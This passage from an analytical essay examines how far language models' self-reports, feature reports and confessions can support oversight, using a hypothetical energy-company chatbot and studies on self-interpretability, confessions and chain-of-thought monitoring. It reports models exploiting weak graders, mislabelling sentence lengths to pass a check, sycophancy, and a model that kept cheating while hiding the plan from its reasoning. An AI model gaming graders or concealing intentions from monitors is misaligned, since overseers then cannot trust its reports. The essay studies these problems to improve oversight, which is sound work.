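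The comparison with people is a questionable standard, because a model's self-report could predict its behaviour without following human patterns. Instructing models to be agreeable gave better evidence, because it changed the self-report without reliably changing the behaviour. Han and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and the largest Qwen model did match the directions seen in people 82% of the time.

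Narrower questions seem to work better. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models' stated intentions about a specific behaviour substantially predicted what they did later in the same session. The intentions were still in the context when the models acted, so stating them may have led the models to act consistently with them. That could be useful to an overseer, but it doesn't show that the models were reporting a tendency they already had.

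Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared three frontier models with six smaller ones on tests that included discrimination and sycophancy. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better, and their more detailed predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. These predictions seem to reflect general knowledge of how AI assistants usually behave. General knowledge could also have produced GPT-4's table for Keats.

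*AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they handle their own mistakes, and 96.4% of the answers were that they admit them explicitly. In actual tasks, they did so 22.9% of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model that always named its most common habit would give the same answer 100% of the time, even if it followed that habit less often. But explicit admission was the most common habit of only one of the 14 models.

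### Whether a calmer tone makes a text more ethical

Chang's system regulates behaviour through emotion. The argument for it holds only if emotions shape wording, wording reveals harm, and changing the wording removes the harm.

The link between emotion and wording is the best supported. Chang's *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (2025), an earlier version of his ICML paper, gives rage and contempt as examples of emotions that can lead to hate speech. That is true of many people, although psychologists disagree about how much emotion drives moral judgement in general. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a rationalist tradition, which emphasises deliberate reasoning, with an intuitionist one, which emphasises quick emotional reactions. In models, an active emotion concept can change behaviour without changing the tone, as when researchers steered Claude towards desperation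 and it cheated while still sounding calm. Harm can also occur without emotion; for example, the insurer's chatbot may simply have had the wrong date.

The link between wording and harm is weaker. The insurer's reply and the nurse's complaint are counterexamples, and so are the loan decisions, for a different reason. Each of Claude's rejections could read as sober and fair. The harm would appear only when someone compared many decisions, so no analysis of a single text could find it.

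Rewording a text can leave its harm unchanged. A rejected applicant, for example, is no better off with a kinder letter. Chang's rewrite of the passage about immigrants keeps the original figure for illegal entries. If that figure were false, it would still be false in the calmer version, where readers might find it more believable. The rewrite also replaces "flooding" but introduces "influx", a milder word for flowing in. Chang credits the new version with calling immigrants "newcomers", but the word doesn't appear in the text he prints. A reviewer who read only the list of changes would miss this small error.

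Chang could reasonably reply that in hate speech and manipulation, the wording is much of the harm. Comparing people to vermin degrades them whatever statistics the writer cites, and removing the comparison removes that harm. A charity appeal that calls anyone who doesn't donate today heartless pressures readers through its wording. Without that line, readers still learn about the charity and can decide freely.

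This reply is a stronger reason to check for particular features than to adjust a text's overall emotion. The appeal could be loving in tone and still persuade through guilt, an emotion that BEAM leaves out. The nurse's complaint would still need an exception, because the same words serve a different purpose when quoted.

### What a reviewer can use an explanation for

A model's ethical explanation is useful as a list of considerations, whether or not they influenced the model. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) concludes that models show substantial moral knowledge when researchers elicit it well, so a reviewer may find a good point in an explanation that they had missed.

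The reviewer can also check the stated reasons. If a model gives the applicant's debt as its reason for rejecting a loan, the reviewer can look up the debt and the bank's limit. A false or irrelevant reason is enough to reopen the case, even if the real cause remains unknown. It helps to ask without revealing which answer the reviewer favours, because models may fit their justifications to the person asking. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this habit as "moral mimicry".

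When time is short, the finished text deserves more attention than the reasoning. Rakshit and colleagues had other models revise GPT-4o's output to fit its stated values. Revising the advice raised the match from 0.451 to 0.577, while revising only the reasoning raised it from 0.432 to 0.444. The system that guided the revisions also scored them, which favours revising the advice. But human judges also preferred the revised advice to the original about two thirds of the time, compared with 57% to 60% for revised reasoning.

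A model's decision may be influenced by something its explanation doesn't mention. A bank that wants to know whether religion affects its model's loan decisions should repeatedly submit applications that differ only in religion and compare the results.

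## What happens when feedback and training act on the reports

A list of features helps an overseer only if correcting the list changes what the model does. In the last step of Chang's procedure, user feedback adjusts the model's rules, but he only outlines this step, so anyone who builds the system has to decide how a correction takes effect.

### One round of feedback

Suppose a customer tells an energy company's support chatbot that her radiators are cold and the thermostat must be broken. The chatbot sympathises, tells her she is right and orders a new thermostat. The actual problem is low water pressure in the boiler, which she could have fixed herself in five minutes.

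A reviewer asks the chatbot which features it used in the reply. It lists "warm reassurance" and "agreement with the user's view". She accepts the first, rejects the second and adds one of her own, which is to ask for the pressure reading before naming a cause. She can apply these corrections in three ways:

| Route | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions the model reads before each reply | The model's parameters |
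| Filter | The draft, before the customer sees it | Whatever led to the draft |
| Training | The parameters, and so possibly every reply | Nothing for certain |

A new instruction in the prompt can affect every word of the reply and which part the chatbot orders. But the chatbot may follow the instruction too narrowly, so that it stops saying "you're right" but still orders the thermostat. It may also start arguing with customers whose diagnosis is correct.

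A filter can delete "you're right" from the draft, as DIKE's corrections would, but the order may already have gone through. If the filter checks only the reply, it also can't distinguish agreement with a correct diagnosis from agreement with a wrong one.

Training could weaken the tendency to agree, and the effect would remain even if someone deleted the prompt. But training strengthens whatever gets a good score, so if reviewers mark down the phrase "you're right", the model can learn to agree in other words.

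The reviewer then has to check new replies. If she asks for another feature report, agreement might well be missing from it. But if she used the prompt, the instruction not to agree could by itself cause the model to leave agreement off the list.

It would be better to send the chatbot pairs of messages that describe the same cold radiators, where only one of them blames the thermostat. The influence of the customer's opinion is then

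$$P(\text{new thermostat}\mid\text{customer blames it})-P(\text{new thermostat}\mid\text{no diagnosis})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gap in agreement was 50 points (70% − 20%) before the correction and 46 points (66% − 20%) afterwards, while the share of replies containing "you're right" fell from 60% to 5%. The correction mostly removed the phrase but left nearly all of the agreement. This could happen even though the original report was accurate, because correctly naming a cause doesn't give anyone control over it.

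### When the flagged feature is an input

Feedback on features is older than large language models, and it originally did give people that control. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) studied programs that sort documents by topic in *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances*. People normally teach such a program by labelling whole documents. The researchers also asked people which words were relevant to a topic, and the program gave those words more weight. People identified over half of the most useful words, and judging a word took them much less time than judging a document.

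A simple classifier of this kind adds up a score:

$$\text{score}=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots$$

Here $x_1$ might be the number of times "puck" appears in an article and $w_1$ the weight of that word in deciding whether the article is about hockey. Someone who says "puck" matters is referring to $x_1$ itself, and the program can raise $w_1$ directly.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did something similar for neural networks, which don't have one weight per input. People marked the inputs that should not matter, and training penalised the network for relying on them. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the parameters small, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

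$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{wrong answers}}+\;\lambda\underbrace{\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\right)^2}_{\text{wrong reasons}}$$

In the first term, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k*, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives that class. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked input *d* as irrelevant to example *n*, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the network's predictions would change if that input changed slightly, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

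In one of their experiments, images of handwritten digits had a grey patch in a corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network relied on the patch and did badly on the test images. When the researchers marked the patch as irrelevant, the network learned to recognize the digits.

The method can't guarantee that it will fix the problem, since a network may get the same information from an input that nobody marked. But the correction does act on what the person objected to.

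The energy company's reviewer has no such input to mark, since "agreement with the user's view" describes the chatbot's reply and isn't an input to the model. She can't tell the company to mark the customer's message as irrelevant either, because the chatbot needs it. Her correction therefore affects the cause only if something connects her words to the computation that makes the chatbot agree.

Researchers with access to the activations could try to provide that connection. They might find a direction that makes the chatbot agree with customers, just as steering Claude towards "loving" made it more sycophantic. They could then penalise or subtract that direction, but they would still have to show that it corresponds to what the reviewer meant. Without such access, the company can only apply the correction and measure what happens to the orders.

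### Training a model to report its decision weights

Another approach is to leave the behaviour alone for now and train the model to report on it accurately. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with decisions whose causes they had chosen.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condominiums. Each option had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for every attribute. A decision-maker chose the option with the larger total

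$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight and $o_i$ is the option's score on that attribute. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for size and +80 for natural light, and everything else is equal. A large, dark flat that scores 0.9 and 0.2 gets −38, while a smaller, brighter one that scores 0.4 and 0.7 gets +32, so he takes the smaller one.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The models never saw the weights. The researchers estimated the weights each model was using from its later choices, and these closely matched the intended weights (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). Then, in separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing the attributes.

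| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the models couldn't guess the weights, which were random, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models also couldn't look back at their choices when reporting, because they had made them in separate conversations. The last row comes from decision-makers whose weights had not appeared in the training on reports.

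The improvement carried over to preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into the models. When the models chose on behalf of 100 new characters, using whatever they had already learned about them, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result they know of for people is about 0.80.

This is much better than untrained feature reports have done. But a correlation of 0.74 still leaves almost half of the variation in the weights unexplained, and common sense helps more in guessing what a familiar character would want than in guessing random weights. The researchers also leave open whether the models introspected. When the models learned a preference, they may also have acquired a tendency to describe it correctly, without introspecting.

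An overseer might not care which explanation is right, as long as the reports stay accurate in new cases. So far the evidence covers only choices between two options with five known attributes. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test other processes, and a writing style has no fixed list of attributes to weigh.

The energy company could still use the format. It could ask the chatbot how much weight it gave to the customer's own diagnosis, the error code and the age of the boiler, instead of asking for a list of features. The company can then vary each of these inputs and see whether the orders change as the reported weights imply.

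### Training on experiments inside the model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on the results of experiments instead of on preferences chosen in advance. In the experiment closest to ordinary use, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions ending in a hint such as "Hint: A", recorded whether the hint changed the model's answer, and then trained a copy of the model to predict the result.

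A more technical experiment replaced some of the activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of". The copy had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. The researchers also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the same predictions about Qwen:

| Who predicts Qwen3-8B's answers | Effect of the hint | Effect of replaced activations |
|---|---|---|
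| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% correct | 64.0% correct |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% correct | 54.1% correct |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% correct | 5.0% correct |

Untrained Qwen predicted that the hint would matter in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had balanced the questions so that it mattered in about half. An overseer who relied on Qwen's answers would have concluded that it rarely used hints.

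Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage over Llama to privileged access to its own workings. Their third experiment suggests that much of the advantage comes from similarity between the model giving the explanation and the model being explained. In that experiment, models learned to describe what activates a given direction inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 at describing itself, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and a version trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen scored 70.3. Close relatives did just as well as the model itself, which is consistent with Song and colleagues finding no advantage over a near-identical model. The experiment with hints had no close relative of Qwen for comparison.

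This may be good news for oversight, because a developer doesn't need the model to have a special view of itself if a trained copy can describe it. The researchers worked this way in the experiments, training the explainer and keeping the model it explained fixed. With only 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure.

The same paper suggests doing the reverse, training a model's *behaviour* to match an explanation of how it ought to behave. This is close to what Chang wants. The reviewer would cross out "agreement with the user's view", and training would continue until the customer's guess no longer affected the orders. Li and colleagues mention this only as a possibility. The match would have to be measured from the orders, because a model can also match an edited description by repeating it.

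Later work has examined whether models can report general habits picked up from narrow training. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) distinguishes broad reports, such as "I give false information", from narrow ones that paraphrase the training examples, such as a model's report that it can say the moon is made of cheese. Broad reports are more useful to an auditor who already has the examples. Meta-level feedback also needs broad reports, because a rule has to cover cases nobody has seen.

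For a model trained on obvious lies, the study's method produced broad and correct reports in 420 of 500 attempts, while a rival method produced none. But in a test involving German cities, the rival produced a larger number of broad reports. Neither method is reliable enough yet for an auditor to use alone, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which one suits a given model.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that, unlike those so far, needs no answer key. After a model replies, a further instruction prompts it to write a "confession" that lists what the reply was supposed to achieve, assesses whether it did, and mentions any doubts. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the reply, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

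In one example involving sentence length, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking, labelled its sentences "(12)", "(18)" and "(12)", presumably because a careless grader would accept the labels. The sentences, as OpenAI printed them, have 11, 19 and 20 words. In its confession, the model reported that it hadn't met the requirement.

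Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That isn't the same as missing 4.4% of its violations. The share of violations that go unconfessed is

$$\frac{4.4\%}{\text{share of replies that break an instruction}}$$

The model left out 8.8% of its violations if it misbehaved in half the tests, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. Since the tests were meant to provoke misbehaviour, 8.8% is probably closer to the truth, but a company whose chatbot rarely misbehaves shouldn't expect to miss only one violation in twenty.

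OpenAI also trained a model against a weak grader that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its replies, so their scores rose while their true quality fell. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly every violation. OpenAI thinks giving an honest account, with evidence, is usually easier for a model than inventing a false one that convinces the grader.

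That result is encouraging, although OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. The assumption behind it seems safest when the evidence is in the text. A grader can count the words in the chef's letter, for example, but it can't tell from a reply about radiators that the customer's guess determined the order.

OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, for example when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The energy company's chatbot could easily be confused in the same way. If nothing in the conversation suggests that the thermostat is fine, the chatbot may sincerely state in its confession that it followed every instruction.

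### Rewarding a report for sounding acceptable

The separation of rewards matters because a report and the behaviour it describes can change independently. Suppose the energy company trains its chatbot on customers' ratings, which average 8 points when it agrees with them and 6 when it doesn't. The company adds 3 points for a good feature report. Everything then depends on what "good" means:

| What the chatbot does | Report must sound acceptable | Report must be accurate |
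|---|---|---|
| Agrees and reports it | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8 + 3 = **11** |
| Agrees and leaves it out | 8 + 3 = **11** | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| Doesn't agree, and reports no agreement | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

If a report loses its points whenever it mentions agreement, the chatbot scores best by agreeing with customers and leaving that out of the report. Scoring reports for accuracy instead would reward it for admitting that it agreed. It agrees in both cases because agreeing still earns better ratings. To change this, the company would have to change how it scores the answers themselves, perhaps by checking whether the radiators are warm a week later.

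The experiment closest to this one used a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

Unlike a feature report, a chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model can use it to work the answer out. Developers can also more easily avoid rewarding or penalising it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reasoning can contain information that training discourages a model from showing in its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. A feature report is itself an output, so if customers or reviewers rate the conversations that contain it, ordinary training will already favour reports that people like.

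OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. They cover only this stage of training, not how companies deploy the finished model.

Such a rule can be hard to follow. OpenAI had already disclosed in 2026 that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour), but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an outside group that reviewed the analysis, mostly agreed with it.

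These accidents show that some exposure can occur without visible damage. They don't conflict with Baker's result, because a grader that happens to see the reasoning may put little pressure on it, whereas Baker's penalty targeted the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI was then using did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, though OpenAI expects it to decline under enough pressure.

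### Acting on a report without spoiling it

Meta-level feedback conflicts with the main idea behind confessions, which is that a model reports honestly because it isn't penalized for what it admits. In Chang's loop, a person reads the report and objects to a feature, and the system acts on the objection. If the system lowers the reward for any reply whose report mentions agreement, the model can again earn more reward by leaving agreement out of its report.

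The company can avoid this by using the report to decide what to test. When the chatbot lists agreement, the company sends its pairs of messages and measures how far the customer's guess affects the orders. It then trains on that measurement, so a chatbot that stopped reporting agreement but continued to agree would gain nothing.

Rewarding accuracy needs the same kind of measurement, since someone has to know what an accurate report would be.

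Some checks should stay out of training. The company might train on messages that blame the thermostat and keep those that blame the pump for testing. If the chatbot then ignores guesses about thermostats but still orders a pump whenever a customer suggests one, it has learned to ignore only the kind of guess it was trained on. Similarly, if the company uses a probe for agreement in training, the training might weaken the agreement or only make it undetectable to that probe, so the company would want a second measure not used in training.

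Even if training never rewards the reports, a developer can make them less reliable by using them to choose between models. Suppose the company trains ten versions of the chatbot, asks each for feature reports and releases the one that mentions agreement least. That version may agree least, or it may be the worst at reporting. Testing it with the pairs of messages would show which.

Another option is to separate the reporter from the model, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) does. Its honest reporter is an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is active only while the model reports, so training it can't change the model's normal replies. Training a model to confess, by contrast, changes the same parameters that produce its replies, and could in theory make them worse. A separate adapter doesn't make the reports accurate, though, and pressure to sound acceptable would distort its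 reports as easily as a whole model's.

Developers have begun to measure the quality of this evidence in its own right. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes checking monitorability during training and before deployment. A company that relied on feature reports would need a similar check after each round of training, because reports that were accurate before may no longer be.

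### Why ask the model at all?

People ask a colleague why she did something because they can't see what she is thinking. A developer can read every number inside a language model, so it is fair to wonder why they should bother with its self-reports, which are shaped by the same training that teaches the model what people like to hear.

Developers already read activations on a large scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token it produces, as part of a monitoring system that adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

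A stronger version of the objection is that a trained copy of a model should explain the model's internal states at least as well as the model's own reports do. Anything the model can report about those states must be present in its activations. A developer could train the copy to interpret those activations, and the copy would start with the same knowledge as the original. Experiments by Li and colleagues support this to some extent, since their best explainers were trained copies, and closely related models did about as well.

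For a developer, the objection is largely right about accuracy, but someone still has to decide what a probe should look for. The energy company's engineers might have probes for anger and deception but never have thought of building one for agreement. A model's answer can suggest that they build it. Reports are also easy to obtain without special tools. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions and monitoring the reasoning behind its answers improved monitoring further.

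The more common reply is that people outside the developer have little access to the model. The energy company probably rents its model from a developer that doesn't release the weights, and its customers have even less access. A few outsiders have more. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November 2026. The assessors can receive copies of models from different stages of training, and one of them, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals. But thezvi argues that this falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

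Lack of access to a model's internals is a good reason to want self-reports, but it doesn't make them more trustworthy. The people who depend on them most are the least able to check them against activations. They have to trust that the developer hasn't trained the model to give pleasing answers. Training a model to report accurately also tends to need the developer's cooperation. Plunkett and colleagues worked at universities and could train GPT-4o only because OpenAI lets outsiders fine-tune it.

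Their study also shows that an outsider can check a model's reports without access to its weights. They worked out how much each attribute mattered from the models' choices alone, then compared the reports with those results. The energy company can do the same with a few hundred pairs of messages. If the chatbot lists agreement with the customer, the company can start with the pairs that test for it. The company should send those pairs even if the chatbot doesn't list it, because agreeing with customers is a common fault.
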